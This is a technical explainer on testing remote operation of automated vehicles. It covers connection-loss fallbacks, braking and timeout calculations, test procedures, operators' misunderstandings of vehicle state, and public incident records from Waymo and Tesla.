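In their 2026 paper, Brettin and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that reaches roadworks. The ADS cannot drive through them, so it calls an operator. The operator guides the vehicle to the far end, where the ADS takes over again. If the connection fails halfway, the vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

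They then ask whether the roadworks lie inside the operational design domain of the automated driving system. If so, the system could drive through without an operator. If not, the vehicle's only backup if the connection drops is the same system that has just requested help because it could not handle the roadworks.

This dilemma does not cover the common case in which the ADS can perform a manoeuvre but needs permission. The shuttle behind the parked van needs an operator's approval to enter the oncoming lane, but if the connection fails during the pass, its ADS can still finish the pass or stop. In roadworks where the cones contradict the painted lines, the ADS may be unable to locate the lane and therefore to choose a safe place to stop. For each type of help request, testers should therefore check whether the ADS could finish the manoeuvre, or at least stop safely, without the operator.

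The EU regulation avoids part of the problem by stopping the vehicle first. Under Annex II, as published on EUR-Lex, an ADS that reaches the boundary of its ODD must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn the remote operator. The vehicle may not set off again until the cause of the stop is gone. Read literally, this means that a vehicle stopped by roadworks outside its ODD would have to wait until the workers leave or someone standing nearby drives it out at walking pace.

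### What happens behind a vehicle that simply brakes

The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line as soon as the connection fails. Germany's ordinance on remote driving, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, goes further by requiring the vehicle to detect the loss of a necessary data link by itself and be able to stop in as safe a place as possible without endangering other road users. The ordinance does not specify how the vehicle should do this, and it permits driving functions that do not qualify as highly automated driving.

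Members of the same Braunschweig group had already examined this fallback. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue that driver assistance cannot take over when the connection is lost. Lane keeping and cruise control need a driver to supervise them, and the remote driver can no longer do so. Automatic emergency braking reacts only to an imminent collision. They also simulated the risk of a rear-end collision when the vehicle stops suddenly and the following driver sees no red light or pedestrian that would explain it.

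The simulation used drone recordings of a straight city street with a speed limit of 50 km/h. The researchers selected pairs of vehicles in which one was clearly following the other, with no pedestrians or cyclists close by. This gave about 186,000 starting scenes with real speeds and gaps. In each scene, the connection failed immediately and the front vehicle braked to a stop at either 3.41 or 1.71 m/s². The higher value is a compromise between everyday and emergency braking.

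The researchers modelled the following driver in two ways. In the sudden braking model, the driver does nothing during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s². The intelligent driver model, a formula from traffic research, continuously adjusts acceleration based on the speed and the gap. The researchers delayed its output by the reaction time. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision.

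| Reaction time | Front brakes at 3.41 m/s², sudden braking model | Front brakes at 3.41 m/s², intelligent driver model | Front brakes at 1.71 m/s², sudden braking model | Front brakes at 1.71 m/s², intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
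| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

Reaction times of 2 or 2.5 seconds are not extreme. Brettin and colleagues cite a study of real driving that used 2 seconds for the great majority of drivers, and a US road design guide that uses 2.5.

If the front vehicle brakes more gently, the vehicle behind can follow much more closely without hitting it. When both are travelling at 50 km/h and brake equally hard, the gap between them must be at least the distance the follower covers while reacting, which is 28 metres in two seconds. If the front vehicle brakes half as hard as the follower, a gap of 7 metres is enough. However, the front vehicle then needs about 56 metres to stop instead of 28, so it may hit something ahead.

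The percentages are not crash rates, because consecutive video frames of the same two vehicles count as separate scenes and the simulation does not model how often connections fail or how often someone follows closely. The result also depends heavily on the driver model. With gentle braking and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, one model gives 37% and the other 83%. The higher figure is probably too pessimistic, because that model keeps using information that is 2.5 seconds old, even after a real driver would have noticed the brake lights and started watching closely. The study is good evidence that a sudden stop can cause a collision in ordinary city traffic, but a manufacturer could not use its percentages to calculate the risk of a particular service.

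The simulation also leaves out steering, and on a bend, a shuttle that brakes in a straight line can leave its lane before it stops. Suppose the connection fails just as the shuttle enters the bend used earlier, which has a radius R of 50 metres and 45 centimetres of room on each side. If the shuttle travels a distance s straight ahead before stopping, it ends up about s²/2R from the middle of the lane. Braking at 4 m/s² from 30 km/h, it needs 8.7 metres to stop, which puts it 75 centimetres from the middle, so it leaves its lane even if it brakes at once. If it waits half a second before braking, it can stop within the lane only from about 20 km/h or less.

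One remedy is the free corridor, a method from the Technical University of Munich. The operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow while braking if the connection failed at that moment, and the operator has to drive so that this path stays clear. The vehicle needs some ability to steer itself along the path. Brettin and colleagues point out that a long corridor forces the operator to drive slowly, while a short one requires hard braking, which again risks a collision from behind. Even if the corridor is clear when the connection fails, a pedestrian may enter it a second later.

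### Limiting remote operation to places where the vehicle can stop by itself

The 2026 paper by Brettin and colleagues proposes a different limit. A remote operator should control or assist a vehicle only in conditions in which the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. They call these conditions the teleoperation ODD. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can guarantee the connection. Manufacturers can install several modems, but they do not control the radio masts or the number of other people using the network.
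2. The vehicle must therefore be able to reach a minimal risk condition without the operator.
3. Outside its own ODD, the ADS cannot be relied on to do this.
4. A dedicated system on the vehicle should do it instead, and the conditions that this system can handle set the limit for remote operation.

This differs from the more usual approach of measuring network coverage and allowing remote operation wherever the signal is good. With the dedicated system, safety no longer depends on coverage, though coverage still matters for running a service. The connection would then need only ordinary quality management instead of a safety rating under ISO 26262, which is hard to assign to a public mobile network.

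The paper's use case is a motorway with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The ADS can drive there in dry weather but not in rain, so an operator takes over when rain begins. If the connection then fails, the dedicated stopping system, which can handle both dry weather and rain, stops the vehicle. Neither system can handle snow, so an authority could allow the service in summer, when snow is very unlikely, and forbid it in winter.

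If it snows in summer, Brettin and colleagues expect the ADS to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre as the snow begins. That works when the weather changes directly from dry to snow. But if rain turns to snow, the ADS is already outside its ODD, so the operator or the dedicated system has to stop the vehicle before the snow becomes too heavy for the dedicated system.

The use case therefore assumes that the vehicle recognises the boundary in time, but the paper describes how a vehicle could cross one unnoticed. It also assumes that there is somewhere safe to stop, which may not be true on a bridge or between two rows of cones. Finally, it assumes that the dedicated system still works when the ADS does not. If both use the same camera and spray obscures it, the problem that made the vehicle call the operator also disables its backup. Testers should cover or disconnect the shared sensors one at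 a time and then cut the connection.

The proposal is also harder to implement than it may seem. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a system that can always reach a minimal risk condition without human help is in effect a level 4 system, and companies often use remote operators to avoid having to build one for difficult places. Still, stopping is easier than driving. To stop in roadworks, the system has to find a few dozen metres of free road, but it does not have to understand a worker's hand signals or find the way out.

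Standards bodies disagree about which system should perform the manoeuvre. ISO 23793-1, the standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, assigns it to the automated driving system (ADS) rather than a dedicated system. The British guide BSI Flex 1886 requires the vehicle to have enough self-driving ability to stop safely when the link fails, and describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre" in many situations. Neither the proposal nor its use case includes a test with a real vehicle, so a manufacturer that adopts the idea still has to show that its stopping system works.

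### How long to wait before stopping

A vehicle usually detects a lost connection by monitoring a heartbeat, a short message that the station sends at regular intervals. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the vehicle begins to stop. Until then, it normally keeps following the last command it received.

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes

13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 24 metres.

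A timeout of 0.5 seconds adds 7 metres, for a total of 31. The table gives the total for other timeouts, assuming that the brakes respond immediately. If they take 0.3 seconds to respond, the vehicle needs another 4 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

| Timeout | Total distance from 30 km/h | Total distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 m | 24 m |
| 0.2 s | 10 m | 27 m |
| 0.5 s | 13 m | 31 m |
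| 1 s | 17 m | 38 m |
| 2 s | 25 m | 52 m |

A long timeout leaves the vehicle moving with nobody in control, while a short one makes it stop for every brief gap in the connection. The braking simulation shows that a needless stop can itself cause a collision. The choice of timeout therefore depends on how often gaps of each length occur on the actual route.

Messages get lost in bursts, for example when the vehicle passes under a bridge or its modem switches to another mast, so the average loss rate can't show how often a timeout will cause a needless stop. If the station sent ten heartbeats a second and 1% of them were lost at random, five in a row would disappear about once in 30 years, and a timeout of 0.5 seconds would almost never cause a needless stop. Bursts make such gaps more common, so testers have to drive the route at different times of day and record them.

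Suppose the recordings show 40 gaps longer than 0.2 seconds in 100 hours of driving, four longer than 0.5 seconds and two longer than one second. Raising the timeout from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds avoids 36 stops and adds 4 metres to the stopping distance from 50 km/h. Raising it again to one second avoids only two more stops and adds another 7 metres, so 0.5 seconds looks like the better choice on this route. At a higher speed or in narrower lanes, the vehicle may not have room for the extra distance and would have to drive more slowly.

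The vehicle can also respond in two stages. It could brake very gently after 0.2 seconds without a heartbeat, then begin the minimal risk manoeuvre after 0.5 seconds. Gentle braking for 0.3 seconds hardly changes the speed, so the vehicle loses almost no time if the connection returns before the manoeuvre begins, and the brake lights give the driver behind an earlier warning.

A timeout alone misses two kinds of failure. If every message arrives 800 milliseconds late but at regular intervals, the timer never runs out, so the vehicle must check when heartbeats were sent, as it does for commands. And if the connection repeatedly fails for 0.4 seconds and returns for 0.1, a vehicle with a 0.5-second timeout keeps driving although it is cut off 80% of the time. An additional limit on the total time without contact, for example one second in any five, would detect this.

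### Testing the loss of the connection

Testers should test each of the following failures at the highest permitted speed and, for the shuttle, at the start, middle and end of the pass around the van.

| Failure | How to produce it | Correct result | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cut | Disconnect all the vehicle's modems at once, on a straight road and in the tightest bend | The vehicle detects the loss and stops within its limits | Time until braking, stopping distance, deceleration, lateral deviation |
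| Gradual degradation | Increase delay and packet loss in steps over a minute | The vehicle slows down, then stops at the declared limit | Delay, packet loss and speed at each reaction |
| Only the video is lost | Block data from the vehicle to the station | The vehicle stops even though commands still arrive | Time until braking, commands carried out after the loss |
| Only the commands are lost | Block data from the station to the vehicle | The vehicle stops, and the station warns the operator | Time until braking, time until the warning |
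| Loss during a transfer | Cut the connection after each message in the handover | One controller is active at all times | Time with two controllers or none |
| Connection returns during the stop | Restore it just after braking begins, halfway through, and just before standstill | The vehicle completes the stop | Change in deceleration, final position, old commands carried out |
| Unstable connection | Cut and restore it repeatedly, each time for less than the timeout | The vehicle stops once the total time without contact is too long | Total time without contact, distance travelled |

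Losing the connection in one direction is harder to detect than losing it in both. If only the video fails, the vehicle still receives heartbeats and may treat the connection as working, while the operator is steering without seeing the road. Each side should therefore include in its messages the number of the last message it received from the other. If the vehicle has sent heartbeats 101 to 110 and the station still confirms only number 100, the vehicle can detect that its data are not getting through. The video needs the same check, because heartbeats can arrive when the much larger video stream does not.

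A message lost during a transfer can leave the operator's station and the vehicle with different records of who is driving. Suppose the operator releases the shuttle after passing the van, but the release message never arrives. The operator lets go of the wheel, believing that the ADS has taken over, while the shuttle still waits for steering commands. If the release arrives but the confirmation gets lost, the ADS drives while the station still shows the operator in control. Extra confirmations don't solve this, because the last one can always get lost. The vehicle alone has to decide which controller is active. If a transfer remains incomplete and the current controller is no longer sending commands, the vehicle stops.

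*Test Cases*, from VALU3S, the European research project with the slow tow truck, describes testing a sudden, complete loss of connection by switching off the Wi-Fi access point while someone is operating the vehicle. The expected result is a "safety stop", but the test sets no maximum time, stopping distance or deceleration, so a vehicle that began to brake after five seconds would pass.

In the project's heartbeat tests, the connection stays open as long as heartbeats arrive less than 500 milliseconds apart. If heartbeats, commands and video all stop for longer than that, the connection closes and the operator's station shows a loading screen. The test does not require the vehicle to stop, and the loading screen does not protect anyone in front of the vehicle. The test also does not cover heartbeats stopping while commands still arrive. The limit leaves no margin for a heartbeat sent every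 500 milliseconds, because the gap exceeds the limit whenever one message is delayed slightly more than the one before.

In another test case, testers interrupt a camera stream for more than two seconds and check that the picture disappears from the screen. Again, the test does not require the vehicle to stop. In two seconds, the tow truck travels 2.8 metres at its top speed of 5 km/h, while a vehicle at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres.

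VALU3S also tests redundancy by disconnecting one of the vehicle's mobile routers as it drives. The vehicle must remain operable, with no distortion or extra delay in the video. However, both routers may depend on the same mast, so testers should also disable everything that the two connections share.

The limits for delayed commands conflict. The requirement for the tow truck allows a delay of at most 50 milliseconds, but to pass one test the vehicle must remain operable at any delay below 150 milliseconds, and to pass another it must make a safety stop at exactly 150. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the truck would violate the requirement but pass the first test.

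The European Commission's rules for automated valet parking include a test for losing the wireless connection between the car and the equipment in the car park. That equipment can include sensors that help the car find its way, so losing the connection may affect what the car can detect as well as what it can receive. The tester interrupts the signal while the car is driving, then waits, if necessary, until the car treats the loss as permanent.

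The procedure sets no maximum waiting time and does not specify what the car should do while it waits. At the highest permitted speed of 30 km/h, a car that waited five seconds would travel 42 metres. The procedure also does not specify where the car should stop or what should happen if the signal returns. The authority has to decide these points when it sets the pass criteria. Because the test involves no override, passing it is weak evidence of how the car would behave if it lost the connection during one.

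### Who should have control when the connection returns

If the connection returns after the shuttle has begun to stop, the operator might want to take over again immediately, especially if the shuttle is about to stop in the oncoming lane. But the operator has missed the last few seconds, the station's steering wheel may no longer match the road wheels, and the driver behind is already reacting to the brake lights. If the connection is unstable, control could also pass back and forth several times during one stop.

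The system that is stopping the shuttle should therefore keep control until the shuttle is stationary. The operator may ask for harder braking but may not steer or cancel the stop. If finishing the pass is safer than stopping in the oncoming lane, the onboard system has to choose that from the start, because the connection may not return. The shuttle should also discard every command sent before the connection was lost, including any that the network delivered late.

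Once the shuttle has stopped, the operator should have to open a new session, look at current video and give a new command. The German ordinance in the Bundesgesetzblatt allows remote driving to resume only after someone has identified and fixed the condition that triggered the stop. This rule is easy to apply to a broken modem but harder to apply to a lost radio connection. If the signal drops for a second and returns by itself, nobody may find the cause. If the vehicle is in a tunnel, the cause is obvious, but the operator cannot fix it. The ordinance also allows someone in the vehicle to take over, but an empty vehicle can block a junction for a long time before anyone reaches it.

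A manufacturer could test whether the cause is gone by checking that the connection stays within its limits for a set time, such as ten seconds, and that the route ahead does not lead straight back into the same gap in coverage. The manufacturer would have to agree on this interpretation with the authority, because the ordinance does not mention it.

Testers should also have the operator keep pressing the accelerator and turning the wheel while the connection is down, since an operator might well do this when the video freezes. When the connection returns, the shuttle must stay where it is until the operator has released the pedal and deliberately taken control again.

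## How operators misunderstand the vehicle's reaction

An operator with a perfect connection can still be wrong about what the vehicle is doing. They may think the shuttle has accepted a path when it has refused it, or has parked when it is only waiting for a gap in traffic. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer's hazard analysis to cover such misunderstandings. They are hard to find in a test because a false belief often does no harm until the operator acts on it, and a record of where the shuttle drove may show nothing wrong.

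### Five false beliefs

The table sorts the errors by what the operator believes, because what they do next depends on that belief. The examples use the shuttle and the parked van.

| The operator believes | What is true | Likely wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle accepted the command | It refused the path because a cyclist was coming | Turns to another vehicle and leaves the shuttle blocking the street |
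| The ADS is still driving | It has let go and is waiting for steering commands | Takes their hands off the wheel |
| The shuttle has stopped for good | It will set off by itself when the oncoming lane is clear | Tells a passenger to get out, or a mechanic to walk around the front |
| The command had no effect | The effect has not reached the screen yet | Repeats the command or makes it stronger |
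| The picture is current and complete | It is old, or a child is standing where no camera points | Approves a path through the child's position |

When an operator wrongly believes that a command has worked, the mistake is most dangerous if the command was to stop. The ADS should never reject a stop command, but the command can get lost or go to another shuttle. If the operator thinks the shuttle is braking and looks away, it keeps driving with nobody watching.

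Mistakenly believing that the ADS is still driving is mainly a risk in services with remote driving, because the EU regulation requires the ADS to drive throughout. An operator can also make the reverse error and think they are steering while the ADS is in control. They turn the wheel, see no response and turn it further, until the force exceeds the takeover threshold. They then gain control with the wheel at a large angle.

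A parked vehicle and a waiting one look the same on a screen. After a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* distinguishes a system that reaches a minimal risk condition from one that pauses until remote help arrives. An operator needs to know which of these the vehicle has done before sending anyone near it. If the shuttle was only waiting and sets off at 1 m/s², it covers two metres in two seconds, and a mechanic who has just stepped in front of it depends entirely on the ADS to detect them.

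When the vehicle responds late, the operator tends to overdo the command. Suppose they turn the shuttle's road wheels by 5 degrees, see nothing happen for half a second and add another 5. With a wheelbase of 3 metres, the shuttle ends up on a curve with a radius of 17 metres instead of 34. Numbering the commands protects against a message that the network delivers twice, but it doesn't help here, because a second button press creates a new command with a new number.

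An up-to-date picture can also be incomplete. Many stations add a map of the objects the ADS has detected. The operator can't tell whether an empty patch on that map is free road or contains something the sensors missed.

Only some of these errors appear in the command log. Repeated or exaggerated commands are easy to find there. But an operator who wrongly thinks that the shuttle is braking, that the ADS is driving or that the vehicle has parked will probably do nothing, and the log will look the same as if doing nothing had been the right decision.

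### Why operators get it wrong

Psychologists and engineers studied these errors in aircraft cockpits long before driverless taxis existed. Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, published in 1995, has three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means together, and projecting what will happen next. An operator may see a cyclist and understand that the shuttle is waiting for the cyclist to pass, yet fail to foresee that it will set off immediately afterwards. Sharper video helps with perception, but it does not show what the ADS will do next.

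Nadine Sarter and David Woods described mode confusion in airline pilots in another 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* They argued that as automation becomes more independent, more time passes between a person's input and its visible consequences, so the person has less chance to notice a mistake. In remote operation, the network adds to that delay.

A well-known example is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. Investigators were not certain of the cause, but they thought the crew might have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. An operator station has the same weakness if one control does different things in different modes. Turning the wheel might steer the shuttle in one mode and only adjust the ADS's proposed path in another. Testers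 can look for such controls by asking operators, in each mode, to predict what an input will do.

Remote operators can't feel the vehicle move, a cue that drivers rarely think about. Someone sitting in the shuttle feels the brakes at once, but the remote operator has to notice a change in the speed reading, which falls only from 30 to 28 km/h after half a second of gentle braking at 1 m/s². According to *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, operators' awareness of the situation depends mainly on what they see. Moving the operator's seat to simulate motion may not be worth the expense at low speed, because the DLR report found no measurable benefit in slow scenarios. A short tone when the brakes engage would be much cheaper. Sound from the vehicle also lets the operator hear things the cameras may miss, such as a horn from behind or a passenger shouting.

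Operators also join in the middle of a situation. A driver approaching the van at 30 km/h from 80 metres away has almost ten seconds to watch it. The remote operator first sees the shuttle already standing behind the van, and cannot tell whether the van stopped a moment ago or has been there all morning. Replaying the last ten seconds would help, but an operator could mistake the replay for live video. A test of the replay should therefore interrupt operators while they watch it and ask them where the shuttle is now.

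An operator who looks after several vehicles may apply a belief about one vehicle to another, or return to a vehicle whose state has changed. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 participants up to four simultaneous requests from automated vehicles at roadworks. A test of misunderstandings can use the same arrangement, but change the state of one vehicle while the operator is busy with another. For example, the vehicle could stop waiting and start a minimal risk manoeuvre. When the operator returns to it, the tester asks what has happened to it.

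### What the interface experiments measured

Remote driving requires the operator to choose a path and a speed at the same time. Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024), in *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, tested whether separating the two makes the task easier. In one version, participants steered with a wheel and set the speed with buttons on it. In the other two, they placed points on a map, using a mouse in one and a stylus on a touchscreen in the other. The software joined the points into a path, and participants then controlled only the speed as the vehicle followed it.

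Seven academics with experience of teleoperation drove a one-tenth-scale model vehicle around a track of about 30 metres marked with foam cubes. They sat with their backs to the track and tried the three versions in random order. The top speed was 0.35 m/s, equivalent to 12.6 km/h for a full-sized vehicle.

| Measure | Steering wheel | Mouse and keyboard | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time for one lap | 80 s | 101 s | 111 s |
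| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mental demand, mean out of 100 | 52.9 | 35.7 | 37.1 |
| Effort, mean out of 100 | 46.4 | 25.0 | 29.3 |
| Frustration, mean out of 100 | 22.9 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
| Own performance, mean out of 100 | 72.7 | 69.3 | 87.7 |

The steering wheel was clearly faster. At top speed the lap takes about 86 seconds, so participants using the wheel must have cut the corners and hardly slowed down. Participants liked the mouse and keyboard best. Only that version passed the usual threshold of 70 on a standard usability questionnaire, with a median of 77.5 compared with 65 for the touchscreen.

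Wolf and colleagues describe the overall workload with the mouse (a median of 34) as significantly lower than with the wheel (53), but the p-value they give is 0.2033, far above the usual limit of 0.05. This could be a misprint for 0.02, but they also report an effect size of 0.514, which is about what this kind of test gives with seven people and a p-value of 0.2. The p-value is therefore probably correct, and the difference is not statistically significant.

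Participants' comments give some clues about whether they understood the vehicle, which the experiment did not measure. One complained that the line on the map was misleading because the vehicle tended to cut the curves. An operator who expects the vehicle to follow the line exactly could misjudge the gap to the van. The software could display the path the vehicle would actually take, but not everyone used this function, so a safer design would always show it. Participants also disagreed about adding new points while the vehicle was moving, because they could not concentrate on planning and monitoring at once.

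The map also came from a scan made before the drive and was not updated during it, so it would have missed any object placed on the track after the scan. Nobody added one, and the participants knew the course, so Wolf and colleagues say the lack of collisions was to be expected. Repeating the experiment with one extra foam cube, visible to the camera but absent from the map, would show which display operators trust when the two differ. Operators might do worst with the touchscreen, since participants using it looked mainly at the map.

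A high usability score doesn't show that operators understand the situation. Wolf and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which 13 people tried a mock-up of a workstation with six screens and a touchscreen. They rated its usability high and their workload low, but their situation awareness was only medium.

Later studies have focused more on operators who guide the vehicle without driving it. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) evaluated a command-based interface with 14 people who had extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, including one who had commanded an unmanned border patrol vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals and another who had controlled a shuttle with a game controller. The sessions took place over Zoom, which is a reasonable way to ask experienced people whether a command is clear. Testing whether they notice when the vehicle rejects a command also requires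 a real or simulated vehicle that sometimes does so.

### Asking operators what they believe

An operator's performance does not always reflect their understanding of the vehicle. An operator may approve a dangerous path and never learn of the mistake because the ADS waits for the cyclist. Another may understand everything and still clip the van because the steering responds late. Testers therefore need a measure of understanding that does not depend on how the drive ended.

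Endsley developed one for flight simulators, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The simulation stops without warning, the displays go blank, and the participant answers questions about the situation. For remote override, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before the trial, choose the moments at which to pause, for example 0.5, 2 and 10 seconds after the shuttle refuses a path. Don't tell the operator when they will come.
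2. Stop the simulation and blank every screen. On a test track, a safety driver in the shuttle takes over at the same moment.
3. Ask who or what is steering, whether the shuttle accepted the last command, what it is waiting for, and what it will do in the next five seconds if the operator does nothing. Allow "I don't know" as an answer, and ask how sure the operator is of any other.
4. Compare the answers with the vehicle's log and with a recording of the operator's screens.

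Testers need to prepare for the question about the next five seconds, because a log that ends at the pause doesn't contain the answer. In a simulator, they can let the run continue for five seconds with the screens dark. On a track, they have to take the answer from the path and speed that the ADS was planning when the pause began.

Pausing the test at different times after the same event shows how long operators hold a false belief. If half of them are wrong after 0.5 seconds but none are wrong after two seconds, the station is only slow. If a third are still wrong after ten seconds, that third has missed the message.

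Comparing three records also helps to locate the fault. Suppose the shuttle has refused a path:

| What the station showed | What the operator answered | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Accepted | The design of the message, the operator's workload or their training |
| Accepted | Accepted | The station's software |
| Nothing yet | Accepted | Delay, and a station that does not mark the command as pending |
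| Refused | Don't know | The design of the message, though the operator can still check |

If control changed 0.2 seconds before the pause and the picture was 0.3 seconds old, the operator could not have known about the change. Testers should count this as a wrong belief when judging the whole system, because the vehicle was in a different state from the one the operator believed it was in, but it would be unfair to count it against the operator.

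The timing of the pauses can distort the score. If the ADS drives 90% of the time, an operator who always answers "the ADS" when asked who is driving will be right at about 90% of randomly chosen pauses without looking at the screen. Testers should therefore pause about equally often in each state and report the results for each state separately.

Tests should count confident errors separately from "don't know" answers, because the percentage of correct answers doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose operators answer 80 of 100 questions correctly with each of two interfaces. With the first, they say they don't know in 18 of the remaining cases and are confidently wrong in two. With the second, they say they don't know in four and are confidently wrong in 16. An operator who knows that they don't know can wait, look again or stop the shuttle, but one who is wrongly sure has no reason to.

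A formula from weather forecasting, the Brier score, combines correctness and confidence. If the operator gives a statement the probability p, the score is

(p − x)²,

where x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 95% sure that the shuttle has accepted the path scores 0.90 if it has not, while someone who is undecided at 50% scores 0.25 either way. The average can still hide the error that matters. An operator who is 95% sure of 20 true-or-false answers and wrong about one has an excellent average of 0.05, even if that one answer sends the shuttle towards a cyclist. It is also awkward to think in percentages in the middle of a task, so three choices, "sure", "I think so" and "I don't know", may work better in practice.

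#### Does the pause change the answer?

The main objection to this method is that it changes what it measures. After an operator has had to say who is steering, they will probably check the mode indicator more often for the rest of the trial. The pause also gives them time to reconsider, and blanking the screen makes the task partly a memory test. In Endsley's own simulator experiments with fighter pilots, pauses did not measurably affect how well they flew. This is weaker evidence that pauses leave attention unchanged, because an operator can start watching the mode indicator without driving any differently.

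Testers can limit the problem by varying the questions, mixing in runs without pauses, and analysing each participant's first pause separately, because participants have not yet learned what to look for at that point. If commands and reaction times differ between runs with and without pauses, the pauses have changed behaviour.

Other methods avoid the pause but have other problems. The tester can ask a question over the headset while the displays stay on and measure how long the operator takes to answer. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator already knew or knew where to look, but the question adds work at a busy moment. Eye tracking shows whether the operator looked at the refusal message, but not whether they understood it. Operators can also comment on a recording after the drive, which leaves the task undisturbed, but by then they know how it ended. Operators' ratings of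 their own awareness are the weakest choice because they measure confidence. In George and colleagues' steering experiment, drivers who reacted later to a failure tended to report more control.

Testers can also set a trap in which the operator's action reveals what they believe. After the shuttle has stopped for traffic, an actor playing a mechanic asks by phone whether it is safe to walk in front of it. An operator who says yes without first securing the shuttle believes that it will stay stopped. The trap doesn't interrupt the test unnaturally, but it works only once per person and reveals only one belief. It would make sense to pause the test while developing the interface and to use traps in the final trial.

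The same questions could help with a problem Kalaiyarasan and colleagues identified in British trials. The UK code of practice allowed a remote operator to replace the safety driver in the vehicle if the operator had the same level of oversight, but it was unclear how a company could show this. The company could put a safety driver in the shuttle, pause the trial, and ask both people the same questions. If the safety driver correctly predicts what the shuttle will do next in 95% of cases and the remote operator in 70%, they do not have the same oversight.

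### What the records of real incidents establish

The clearest public case of a wrong remote answer occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, when an agent answered "No" to a prompt from a Waymo car asking whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, in daylight and clear weather. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane, and another passed it before the agent replied. The preliminary account does not include the agent's view of the scene or the reason for the answer, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released the account in March.

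The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggested that a slow connection may have given the agent outdated information. Waymo had told the senator that the one-way delay averaged 150 milliseconds for its agents in the United States, and this agent was in Michigan. Such a delay is an unlikely explanation because the car had already stopped for the bus when it contacted the agent, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on. Even a picture several seconds old should have shown them. A frozen picture, a poor camera angle or inattention would fit the facts better, but there is no evidence for any of them.

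The wording of the question may have contributed to the agent's wrong answer. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent might also have inferred from the passing cars that the bus was not loading. Testers can separate these possibilities by showing operators recordings of buses with the signals on and off, with and without other cars passing. Half the operators answer Waymo's question, and half answer two separate questions, one about the vehicle and one about its signals, with "cannot tell" as an option. Testers should then deliberately send the wrong answer to a vehicle on a closed track, facing a dummy bus with its stop arms out. This second test would have shown that the car would drive on if told "No", whatever the agent believed.

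Remote agents' answers do not explain all the school bus violations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety agency, Waymo attributed earlier ones to a software change. The ADS would stop for a bus, determine that the car was in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, almost two months before the incident with the remote agent. The agency opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, and most of the cases behind it came after that update, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). A remote agent was not necessarily involved in each of them.

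A remote agent may also appear in a record without having made an error. In the NTSB's account of a Waymo car that struck a pupil on 24th Street in Santa Monica, the agent acted only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

Wrong control inputs appear in Tesla's crash reports. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the company's descriptions of two crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that the first caused a minor injury. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers a third crash.

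| Crash | What Tesla reported | Test that recreates the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | The operator took over a stopped car, turned left across the street, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h) | Take over beside a kerb. Pause after the first metre and ask which way the wheels point and how far away the opposite kerb is |
| Austin, January 2026 | The operator took over a stopped car, drove straight on and scraped its front left side on a construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h) | Place a barrier near the front left corner. Before the car moves, ask how much room there is on that side |
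| Houston, May 2026 | The operator was helping the car out of a dead-end road when it entered a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph (3 km/h) | Hide a soft obstacle in long grass and ask whether the way is clear. The correct answer is "I can't tell" |

None of these descriptions includes what the operator saw or believed. The operator at the fence may have misjudged the steering angle, overlooked the kerb or reacted to delayed video. A delay of 300 milliseconds would matter beside a barricade, because a car at 9 mph travels 1.2 metres in that time, but Tesla did not give the senator's office an average or worst-case delay. The tests in the table would show whether operators make such errors in similar situations, but they would not prove what went wrong in Texas.

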